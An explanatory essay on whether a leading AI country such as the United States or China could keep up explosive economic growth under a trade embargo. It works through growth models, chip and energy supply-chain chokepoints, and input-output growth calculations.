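# Could one country sustain AI-driven explosive growth under a trade embargo?

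## What would it take for one country to grow explosively on its own?

Explosive growth is economic growth far faster than any large economy has achieved. Researchers commonly set the threshold at 30 percent a year, which would double an economy in about two years and eight months. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 35 years. Some researchers think growth could turn explosive once artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can do all the work that people now do. A few also argue that the country furthest ahead in AI, the leader, could then outgrow all other countries combined.

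The leader would most likely be the United States or China, and neither makes every machine, chip and material that modern industry needs. Other countries could therefore try to limit its growth by refusing to sell to it. Whether such an embargo would work depends on how long the leader could manage without the missing goods and how quickly it could learn to make them.

### Why AI might speed growth up

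Growth has sped up before. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) pointed out that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. The explanation he favoured is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth in those countries has been roughly steady since. AI could restore the loop, with machines taking the place of the extra people.

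Today, a factory owner who keeps buying machines without hiring anyone soon runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) wrote the extreme case as Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B the productivity of each. A is then the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one half and the owners put all output into more machines, the stock grows by 50 percent every year with no new workers.

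That is fast, but it is still exponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate stays the same each year. If research also raises A, the rate itself rises and growth becomes superexponential. Trammell and Korinek expect research to shift towards raising A, since better machines become the most profitable thing to invent once labour no longer limits production. AI that also did the research would strengthen this feedback. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data and capital accumulation reinforce each other and output becomes infinite within a finite time, though either alone would produce only finite growth.

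No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a result of this kind can only describe growth for a limited period. Land, energy or ore must eventually run short. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed natural resource, growth settles back to a constant percentage rate, though possibly a very high one. They doubt such a limit is near. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface.

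*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a physical version of the loop and puts the first doubling time of a robot workforce at about a year. In this version, factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole array can reproduce itself, not any single robot. A country missing one piece of the array would have to buy or build it before its industry could reproduce itself.

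Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even assuming that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5 percent, and their likely range for 2050 was 1 to 7 percent.

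A summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their reasons. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. No developed economy has ever kept up double-digit growth. Chips and energy are scarce, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

The economists' figure of 3.5 percent already assumed rapid AI progress, so faster progress since the survey closed in February 2026 does not refute it. Karger and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement among experts to what capable AI would do to an economy, and less to how soon it would arrive. The growth models assume that machines do all the work, whereas the survey's scenario specifies only what AI is able to do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation and slow adoption could keep it out of use. An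 embargo on a country growing explosively matters only if the models are closer to the truth than the forecasts. But the shortages that the economists named would be more severe in a country that could not relieve them with imports.

### Why the larger economy would pull away

In August 2025 Davidson, by then at Forethought, asked what superexponential growth would do to the balance between countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from a world without trade, in which no country copies another's technology. Each economy follows the same equation:

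Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's initial output, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, where k is a constant that is the same for every country. So an economy twice as large as another grows twice as fast in percentage terms, which widens the gap between them.

Take two economies with outputs of 100 and 50, and let k be 0.0005. The larger starts out growing at 5 percent a year and the smaller at 2.5 percent.

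| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 10 | 200 | 67 | 75% |
| 15 | 400 | 80 | 83% |
| 19 | 2,000 | 95 | 95% |

By year 19 the larger economy is growing at 100 percent a year and the smaller at just under 5 percent. In year 20 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it is no longer usable from that point. If both economies instead grew exponentially at the same rate, however high, the larger would stay exactly twice the size of the smaller. Davidson's argument therefore requires growth to accelerate for long enough that the larger economy pulls well ahead.

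If two countries trade freely, the growth of each depends on their combined output, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries traded with each other, it would be the smaller economy in the table, facing a bloc three times its size. To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, a country has to start with more than half of world output.

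Forethought gives some reasons to think one country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. The American share is already a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be 73 percent, close to Forethought's figure. One historical case is weak evidence that AI would do the same for the United States, however. China might pass the halfway mark instead if the most advanced AI turns out to require a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could meet the condition today.

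Davidson gives most weight to the objection that other countries could copy the leader's inventions and keep pace. He concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. That effort would worsen the leader's trade position, because a country that stops selling its best products abroad earns less foreign currency to buy what it cannot make.

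### No country makes everything

The equation treats output, Y, as a single number. An actual economy produces roads, robots, solar panels and chipmaking machines, and it cannot make up for having none of one by using more of another. No country produces every essential good. Forethought responds to this objection by arguing that a cut-off would hurt everyone. If the United States had passed half of world output when trade stopped, and production everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the American share would be unchanged and the country would still be on course to outgrow the rest.

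The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the cut-off reduces a leader with 60 percent of world output to a third of its former size, and everyone else to two-thirds of theirs, the leader drops from 60 to 20 while the others drop from 40 to about 27. The leader is then the smaller economy, and on Davidson's own equation it falls further behind every year. Even an equal loss slows growth, because growth depends on size. An economy at a third of its former output also grows at a third of its former rate until it recovers. So having more than half of world output before the cut-off is not enough. The leader must still be the larger side afterwards, which depends on which goods each side loses.

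The answer also depends on whether the country chooses to stop trading or is cut off by others. Davidson mostly has in mind voluntary autarky, in which a leading country chooses to stop importing and exporting. A government that plans for this can pick the date, stockpile goods beforehand and keep importing each good until a domestic factory is ready. Davidson thinks this kind of gradual separation is especially plausible.

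A general embargo is a refusal by other states to sell the leader anything. Those states choose when to impose it, and would presumably do so before the leader's new factories are finished. They also need nearly every important supplier to take part, and each supplier gives up a fast-growing customer. When Davidson's article appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The commenter added that an embargo might not work, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start an advanced robot economy.

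A chokepoint embargo is much narrower. It cuts off a chokepoint, which is an essential input with so few suppliers that one or a few states can block it without waiting for the rest of the world. Governments already do this through export controls, which are legal restrictions or licence requirements on sales abroad. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for chip-printing machines, described several in its annual report for 2025. It needs a Dutch licence to export some of its advanced machines, and in November 2025 the European Union extended that requirement to all its members. China restricted exports of certain rare earths in the same year, which worried ASML because of the magnets in its machines. China then suspended the rules for a year under a trade agreement with the United States.

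Under a chokepoint embargo, most trade continues, so the leader's bloc hardly shrinks. An equation that counts only total output would show almost no effect, even if the missing good stopped a whole industry.

### How an AI chip is made

Davidson gives chips as an example of a good that no country could make alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Any account of an embargo also has to use terms from chip production.

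Chipmaking begins with design. Engineers decide what the chip should do, describe its logic in detail and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that description into a map of the physical circuit. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, no chip designed since the mid-1980s would exist without such software. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or more. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers design it for one process node, or generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and a smaller number means a denser chip. The factory that will make the chip, known as a fab, supplies the design rules for its own process, so engineers usually have to rework a design before another fab can produce it.

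The fab starts from a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. It also needs photomasks, which work like stencils and carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Machines then build up the layers one at a time:

1. Deposition lays a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. A coating machine covers the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. Lithography projects the pattern from the photomask onto the photoresist.
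4. Baking and developing fix the pattern and open gaps in the photoresist.
5. Etching removes the material under the gaps, usually with reactive gases.
6. For some layers, a beam of ions changes the electrical properties of the silicon.
7. A final step strips away the remaining photoresist.

The cycle repeats for every layer. A finished wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, by ASML's account.

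Lithography determines how small the features on a chip can be, because light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Ordinary lamps and lasers don't produce EUV light, so the machines make it from molten tin. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how a generator fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it buys from about 5,100 suppliers.

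A fab without EUV can still print fine patterns with DUV by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. At the 7-nanometre node, DUV can take as many as 34 patterning steps where EUV takes nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Each extra step takes time and adds a chance of error, and errors lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A country that loses access to EUV can therefore still make chips, but it gets fewer working chips from the same factory floor and has more difficulty reaching the denser nodes.

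After fabrication, machines saw the wafer into separate chips, test them and package the good ones. As well as protecting an AI processor, packaging places it right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Each stack consists of memory chips connected by wiring that runs vertically through them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins the processor and the HBM on a thin slice of silicon containing wiring, using a process it calls CoWoS. Manufacturers then mount the package on a circuit board and build the boards into servers, which stand in racks in a data centre.

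A shortage at any one stage limits how many chips can be finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows this happening with trade largely open. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC added capacity, and HBM became the tighter limit during 2025. By the second half of that year, four American chip designers were taking nearly all the world's HBM. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, including the EUV machines, at SK Hynix, one of the three main HBM manufacturers.

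## Which parts of the AI supply chain do the United States and China each control?

The United States dominates chip design and makes many of the machines used in chip factories. China makes most of the heavier equipment that an economy run by AI would need in bulk, such as transformers, solar panels, batteries and motors. Several of the most advanced goods come mainly from other countries, usually the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

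For each link in the chain, a country may make the product at scale, make an inferior version, or depend on imports. An inferior version usually lets production continue at a higher cost, but a missing product can stop production.

Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports that an average chip directly involves 25 countries. It also gives each country's share of the main stages, using figures from industry bodies and consultants. The article does not date these shares, so they are only a rough guide.

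### Design software and chip design

The United States has 68 percent of the combined market for chip-design (EDA) software and licensed circuit designs, and China has 3 percent, according to Evertiq's figures. Chip companies license ready-made circuit designs so they don't have to design every part themselves. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, uses older data and puts the American share of the software market alone at 96 percent. Two of the three main software suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but run from Oregon.

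Chinese companies such as Empyrean also sell design software, mostly for less dense chips. An embargo on software is also harder to enforce than one on machines. The Emerging Technology Observatory points out that software and circuit designs are easier to transfer than physical equipment. An installed copy does not wear out, but it does go out of date because each new process node brings new design rules.

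MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* attributes 85 percent of AI chip design and licensed circuits to the United States and 5 percent to China. Nvidia and AMD are the best-known American designers. The Chinese companies Huawei, Cambricon and Biren can design capable processors but are limited to the fabs and memory available to them. Manufacturing probably holds Chinese AI chips back more than design does.

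### Wafers, chemicals and tools

Neither country leads in wafers. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO make about half of the world's 300-millimetre wafers, according to *Japan's AI Supply Chain*, an anonymous investor guide from jpstock-reports. The guide's figures are approximate at best. GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea make much of the rest. GlobalWafers opened a plant in Texas in 2025, so the United States has some domestic production. Chinese wafer makers have grown quickly, but they mainly supply fabs with less demanding processes.

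The photoresist for EUV lithography comes from even fewer companies. The main suppliers are three Japanese firms, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). A good resist has to record very fine lines while needing little light, and improving one of these properties can worsen the other. It must also release almost no vapour, which would contaminate the machine's mirrors. Before using a new resist in volume, a fab has to test it together with its coating, developing, etching and inspection steps.

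Lam Research in the United States and Dongjin Semichem in South Korea are working on alternatives. South Korea's experience suggests that progress will be slow. After Japan restricted exports in 2019, South Korea began making more of its general-purpose chip materials at home. But its dependence on Japan has risen again as chipmaking processes have become more advanced, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*.

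The United States has the largest share in chipmaking tools, at 47 percent, ahead of Japan with 26 percent and the European Union with 18. The five biggest toolmakers are ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, according to TechInsights' *WFE Market Share Summary*. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are American, and together they make machines for deposition, etching, inspection and several other steps.

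Chinese newcomers are gaining ground in chipmaking tools, but lithography is their weakest area. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's production of lithography machines at five a year, against 130 from ASML. The United States has no large lithography company and would have to import complete DUV machines from ASML or from Nikon and Canon in Japan, and EUV machines from ASML.

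### What goes into an EUV machine

ASML is a Dutch company, but the Dutch government may not be the only one that decides who gets its EUV machines. Suppliers make about 80 percent of what goes into ASML's machines, according to *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* (Middleton, 2023), an article on the company's website. About 900 of the 5,100 suppliers in ASML's annual report provide parts for its products. ASML's own factories are in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. An EUV machine has about 700,000 parts, counting those inside its subsystems, and costs around $180 million, by Gilli and colleagues' estimate.

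The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only one that makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines. These machines have to guide light with mirrors because almost all materials, including the glass in ordinary lenses, absorb EUV light. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely made layers, according to ASML. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its surface would deviate from the intended shape by no more than a tenth of a millimetre.

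Zeiss can build the complete optical columns only at two German sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar. Its capacity limits how many machines ASML can produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. ASML planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and about 30 percent more in 2027. Zeiss is expanding Oberkochen, but staff moved into the first new building four years after construction began. More floor space will not shorten the months of machining that each of the newest and largest mirrors requires.

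ASML warns in its annual report that a long interruption at Zeiss would in effect put ASML out of business. Zeiss also depends on ASML, which bought €4.41 billion of goods from Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries in 2025. Zeiss SMT's revenue for the year to September was €5.06 billion. Zeiss developed its EUV optics with more than 1,200 European partners, according to ZEISS SMT's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025).

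The light source is partly American and partly German. ASML develops and makes EUV sources in California, according to its *San Diego at a glance*. The site belonged to Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013 to speed up its EUV work. The laser that hits the tin droplets comes from TRUMPF in Germany. It takes a pulse averaging a few watts and amplifies it more than 10,000 times in five stages, according to TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*.

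Even the German laser has had an American component. Laser Focus World's *Trumpf acquires majority stake in EUV source maker Access Laser* (2017) reported that the part producing the laser's weak starting beam came from Access Laser, a Washington state company in which TRUMPF had just bought an 85 percent stake.

ASML also builds the reticle stage, which holds and moves the photomask, in Wilton, Connecticut. It gained that site in 2001 by buying Silicon Valley Group, the last American lithography maker. In a newsletter on the industry's history, Winston adds that Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid for some of the later development. In 2012 they bought 23 percent of ASML for €3.85 billion and put another €1.38 billion into its research.

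At least three governments could stop the production or sale of EUV machines. The Netherlands could refuse to export them, Germany could withhold the mirrors and lasers, and the United States could withhold the light source and the reticle stage. ASML already needs export licences under both American and Dutch law. But none of the three countries could build the machine alone, because it needs the American light source, the German mirrors and a company that can make them work together.

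Gilli and colleagues consider that last task the hardest. Every subsystem produces heat, vibration or contamination that can disturb the others, and the tolerances are often smaller than an atom. It took engineers at ASML and its suppliers decades of tests and failures to learn how to keep the machine stable. Much of what they know is not written down, and no one person knows all of it. Gilli and colleagues say this is why China would struggle to copy an EUV machine even if it had one to take apart. The United States would face the same difficulty if the Netherlands and Germany cut it off, although it would start with experienced staff in California and Connecticut.

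A country with a working EUV machine would still need Japanese suppliers. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it afterwards. Hoya and AGC are among the two or three companies that make the blank plates for EUV photomasks, and Lasertec makes nearly all the tools that inspect those masks with EUV light.

### Fabs, memory and servers

China has 24 percent of the world's wafer fabrication capacity and the United States has 10 percent, according to Evertiq. Those totals include chips for cars and washing machines. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and MacroPolo attributes 90 percent of them to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Taiwan also has by far the largest share of the foundry market, in which companies make chips to other companies' designs.

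The United States has its own leading-edge chipmaker, Intel. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship processors made with ASML's newest type of EUV machine in volume, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC also has fabs in Arizona, but American fabs don't yet make enough AI chips to replace Taiwan's. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips by multi-patterning with DUV machines, but this method becomes less competitive at denser nodes.

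Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest. But Micron's advanced memory fabs are largely in Taiwan and Japan, so the United States produces very little at home. The Chinese company CXMT is trying to catch up, but it started later and cannot buy EUV machines.

China is the largest provider of ordinary chip assembly, testing and packaging, with 30 percent of world capacity. Taiwan has 28 percent and the United States 3 percent. Attaching high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to an AI processor is more difficult, and TSMC does most of this in Taiwan. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but it handles far fewer AI processors than TSMC. Chinese companies such as JCET also offer advanced packaging, but they have less experience with large AI processors and a smaller supply of HBM.

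Servers are easier to replace because many companies can assemble them. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build most of the AI servers that American firms use, in factories in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly the United States. China assembles its own servers in large numbers. But server factories can produce little without a supply of processors and memory.

### Power equipment and robot parts

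China's position is much stronger outside chips. It makes electrical transformers in large numbers, along with the special steel for their cores. The United States imports most of its large power transformers, from countries including South Korea, Mexico and several in Europe, and has only one domestic producer of the core steel, Cleveland-Cliffs.

Chinese producers have significant control over key equipment in the American electrical grid, according to *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (Price, 2025). Price chairs the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. In *Chained to China* (2025), the commission asks the government for a better tool to identify where China has this kind of leverage, so the government may not know the full extent of American dependence.

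Gas turbines are an exception to China's lead. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large turbines. Chinese companies make some with foreign technology, and their own designs are newer and less proven. China can work around this weakness more easily than its weakness in lithography, because it builds its own coal, nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants.

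More than four-fifths of the world's solar manufacturing is in China at every main stage, from refined silicon to finished panels. The United States assembles many panels but imports most of the cells inside them. Its main alternative supplier is First Solar, an American company whose panels use a thin film of another material instead of silicon wafers.

China also makes roughly three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and an even larger share of some materials in them. The United States has large battery factories, but Korean and Japanese companies own many of them, and the factories rely heavily on Chinese materials.

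A robot joint typically contains a motor, bearings and a reducer, a compact set of gears that slows the motor's rotation and increases its force. China makes all of these at scale. The Japanese companies Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco still lead in high-precision reducers, and Japanese and European firms lead in bearings for the most demanding uses. The United States makes bearings at scale but imports most precision reducers and many small motors. The strongest motors need rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China.

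### Why market share misleads

A hypothetical chip requires ten supplies that cost $100 in total. Nine cost $11 each, and each of these has ten equally large suppliers. The tenth costs $1 and has only one supplier. A country with one of the ten suppliers of every $11 item has 9.9 percent of the market for the chip's supplies. If it stops selling, the chipmaker loses a tenth of those items and may be able to buy more from the other suppliers. A country with only the supplier of the $1 item has 1 percent of the market, but it can halt production by refusing to sell.

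Japan's position in chip materials is similar. Its companies dominate EUV photoresist, although its share of the whole category is only 12 percent in Evertiq's figures, smaller than Taiwan's or South Korea's. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, counted $73.2 billion in sales of all chip materials in 2025, compared with $135.1 billion for chipmaking equipment. Photoresist is a small part of the materials total, but a fab cannot print chips without it, even with the most expensive machines.

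Broad categories also hide differences in quality. China has 24 percent of the world's fabrication capacity, but it could not necessarily make 24 percent of the world's AI chips. *The chip landscape*, an OECD paper that maps the world's fabs, finds limited scope for moving production between them. Spare capacity in a fab that makes chips for cars is little help to a company that has lost its supply of AI processors.

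Another problem is that market shares often reflect who owns a supplier rather than where it produces. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* assigns each supplier to the country where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. By that rule, memory that Micron makes in Taiwan counts as American, and chips that TSMC makes in Arizona count as Taiwanese. Arm, a major supplier of licensed circuit designs, is based in Britain but has a Japanese owner. KUKA builds robots in Germany, but the Chinese company Midea owns it.

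In an embargo, the government of the country where a factory stands can block its exports or take it over, while the owner's government can tell the parent company to withhold spare parts, software and engineers. A Korean-owned battery plant in the United States might therefore keep running for a while after South Korea joined an embargo, but expanding it would be difficult.

To judge whether a state could cut a country off, it helps to ask who makes the exact grade of product a factory needs and how long a replacement would take. The critical product is often obscure. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* highlights wafer bonders and ion implanters, which get far less publicity than ASML's machines but come from very few countries.

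### How the two countries compare

Each country's rating in the table depends on what factories on its soil can make. "Weaker" means that the country makes an inferior version or cannot yet make large volumes. The last two columns list the states best placed to cut off supplies. "Together" means that no state could do so alone.

| Link | United States | China | Could cut off the United States | Could cut off China |
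|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | At scale | Weaker | None | United States |
| AI chip design | At scale | Weaker | None | United States |
| 300-mm wafers | Depends for most | Weaker | Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea together | Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea together |
| EUV photoresist | Depends | Depends | Japan | Japan |
| EUV lithography | Makes some parts, depends for the machine | Depends | Netherlands, Germany | Netherlands, Germany, United States |
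| DUV lithography | Makes some parts, depends for the machine | Weaker | Netherlands and Japan together | Netherlands and Japan together |
| Other chipmaking tools | At scale, with gaps | Weaker at dense nodes | Japan, for some EUV tools | United States, Japan |
| Leading-edge fabs | Too few | Weaker | Taiwan | Taiwan and South Korea together |
| HBM | Depends | Weaker | South Korea | South Korea |
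| Packaging for AI chips | Too little | Weaker | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Servers | At scale, with imported parts | At scale | Taiwan and Mexico together | None |
| Large transformers | Depends for most | At scale | South Korea, Mexico and European states together | None |
| Large gas turbines | At scale | Weaker | None | United States, Germany and Japan together |
| Solar panels | Assembles panels, depends for most cells | At scale | China, for silicon panels | None |
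| Batteries | At scale, with imported materials | At scale | China, for materials | None |
| Motors | Depends for many | At scale | China, for magnets | None |
| Bearings | At scale, with gaps | At scale, weaker in top grades | Japan and European states together | Japan and European states together, for top grades |
| Precision reducers | Depends for most | At scale, weaker in top grades | Japan | Japan, for top grades |

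The United States is closer than China to self-sufficiency in AI chips. It has the software, the designers, most kinds of tools and a leading-edge chipmaker, and it makes important parts of the EUV machine. But it would still need mirrors from Germany, photoresist from Japan and memory from South Korea, and a shortage of any one of them could hold up production.

If a country could manage with older chips, China might be closer to self-sufficiency than the United States. It has more than twice the American fab capacity and at least a weak domestic supplier for most steps, including DUV lithography.

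China is well ahead of the United States in heavy industry and energy equipment. Its main gaps are large gas turbines and the best bearings and reducers, and it has partial substitutes for all of them. It could keep building power plants, factories and ordinary robots with far fewer imports than the United States would need, if it had enough chips to run them.

The two countries would also face different opponents. Most of the chip supplies that either country lacks come from the same five places. The United States and several of those suppliers already restrict sales to China. An embargo on the United States would require its own allies and partners to stop selling it those goods, and China to stop selling it solar cells, battery materials and magnets.

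## What does one missing import do to an economy that builds its own machines?

An economy that loses an import can keep growing quickly if it can make a substitute, even a very expensive one. If it cannot make a substitute at any price, growth stops when the existing stock runs out. Telling these two cases apart requires a model that tracks what each industry uses.

### How input-output tables lead to a growth rate

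An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. That account comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

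The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could expand if it reinvested everything it produced. At that pace every industry grows at the same rate, g, and the output of each good exactly covers its uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to expand every industry by the fraction g. Nothing is left over for households. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g that any mix of industries can sustain. Other mixes grow more slowly because some goods pile up while others run short.

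Every good in the equation has to come from one of the listed industries. If those industries need a tool that none of them makes, the equation has no solution with a growth rate g above zero.

### How fast could a closed economy grow?

Binder calculated this rate for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using official 2017 tables covering 398 industries and adding robots and computing as two more. The calculation assumes that AI and robots do all the work but technology is otherwise unchanged. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers, which is roughly $3,300 per worker.

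The result depends on how much of the time the factories run. At "emergency" utilisation they run day and night, as in wartime, and stop only for things like maintenance and tool changes. Round-the-clock running means they never stop. Each row of the table adds one cost to those in the row above.

| Costs included | Growth rate at emergency utilisation | Growth rate running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
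| Labour is free | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These rates compound continuously, so 0.59 means the economy grows about 80 percent in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. At 0.95 it doubles in about nine months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. The last row depends on an illustrative assumption about how much people would choose to consume, but even 0.32 means growth of about 38 percent a year, above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

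In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, up from 1 percent today, and construction nearly 20 percent, up from 5. The United States would need time to switch to that mix. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The estimate is for a country that keeps its existing trade and has to produce only the additional output at home. A country under a general embargo would also have to replace its existing imports. It would need far more of any specialised machine than it buys today, because machinery would be a much larger share of output.

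### How imports enter the calculation

Binder's equation describes a closed economy, with no exports and no separate supply of imports, which resembles a country under embargo. However, the figures come from a country that was importing heavily.

American tables combine imported and domestic goods in the same entry. If chipmakers bought $60 million of wafers from Japan and $40 million at home, the table would show $100 million of wafers. A closed-economy model then assumes that the domestic wafer industry supplies the full $100 million, with its present methods and at the same price. Likewise, if an American fab owns a Dutch lithography machine, the model treats the machine as something an American industry can make.

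*The Fallacy of Using US-Type Input-Output Tables* (Dietzenbacher, Albino and Kühtz) shows that models built on such tables assume that home production replaces every additional import. This is highly unrealistic in an ordinary forecast, since a growing economy normally imports more. The only valid use the paper identifies is planning for a given level of imports, for example under a quota.

Binder reasonably counts imported goods among those the country must produce, since an embargo resembles an extreme quota. Leaving them out would overstate how fast the economy could grow, because it would treat part of every factory as free. But counting the goods does not show that anyone in the country can make them.

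Binder's comparison with other countries shows how much this matters. Assuming free labour and using a coarser set of 45 industries, Binder obtained a rate of 0.54 for the United States and 0.64 for New Zealand, which imports most of its machinery and could not build a chip fab by itself. New Zealand's rate is higher because its industries use less machinery per dollar of output, and the model doesn't account for where that machinery comes from. Binder found no reliable data for China but would expect somewhat faster growth there than in the United States, because Chinese production relies more on labour.

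Separating out the imports would help only a little. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a 2017 table of imported goods covering 402 industries. However, no survey records which industry used which imports, so BEA assumes that every industry imports the same share of a given product. If the country imported 40 percent of its chips, the table would show both carmakers and data centres importing 40 percent of theirs, even if the data centres imported nearly all of them. The categories are also too broad to reveal most chokepoints, such as a few tonnes of EUV photoresist grouped with other chemicals.

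### A worked example

A hypothetical economy has only two products, parts and a special tool. Robots do all the work, nobody consumes anything and nothing wears out. One plant can make 60 parts a year. Building another plant takes 99 parts and one tool.

At first the country trades one part for the imported tool, so a new plant takes 100 parts in total. Each existing plant makes 60 parts a year, so the number of plants grows by 60 percent a year.

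Foreign suppliers then stop selling the tool, but the country can make it at ten times the cost. A plant can make either 60 parts or six tools in a year. The economy now grows fastest when 99 of every 109 plants make parts and ten make tools. Together they produce 5,940 parts and 60 tools a year, exactly enough for 60 new plants. The economy therefore grows by 60/109, or 55 percent, a year.

| Source of the tool | Cost of a new plant, in parts | Annual growth | Doubling time |
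|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 100 | 60% | 18 months |
| Made at home at 10 times the cost | 109 | 55% | 19 months |
| Made at home at 100 times the cost | 199 | 30% | 32 months |
| Unavailable | No new plants possible | 0% once the store is empty | None |

The imported tool made up only 1 percent of the cost of a plant, so a tenfold rise in its price would add just 9 percent to that cost. A hundredfold rise would roughly double the cost of the plant, but the economy would still grow 30 percent a year.

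If the country cannot make the tool at all, its growth depends on how many it has in store. With 100 plants and 400 spare tools, it can keep growing at about 60 percent a year for a little over three years, until it has 500 plants. Those plants can still make 30,000 parts a year, but without more tools the country cannot assemble them into another plant. If a tenth of the tools wore out each year, the number of working plants would start to fall at that rate once the spares ran out.

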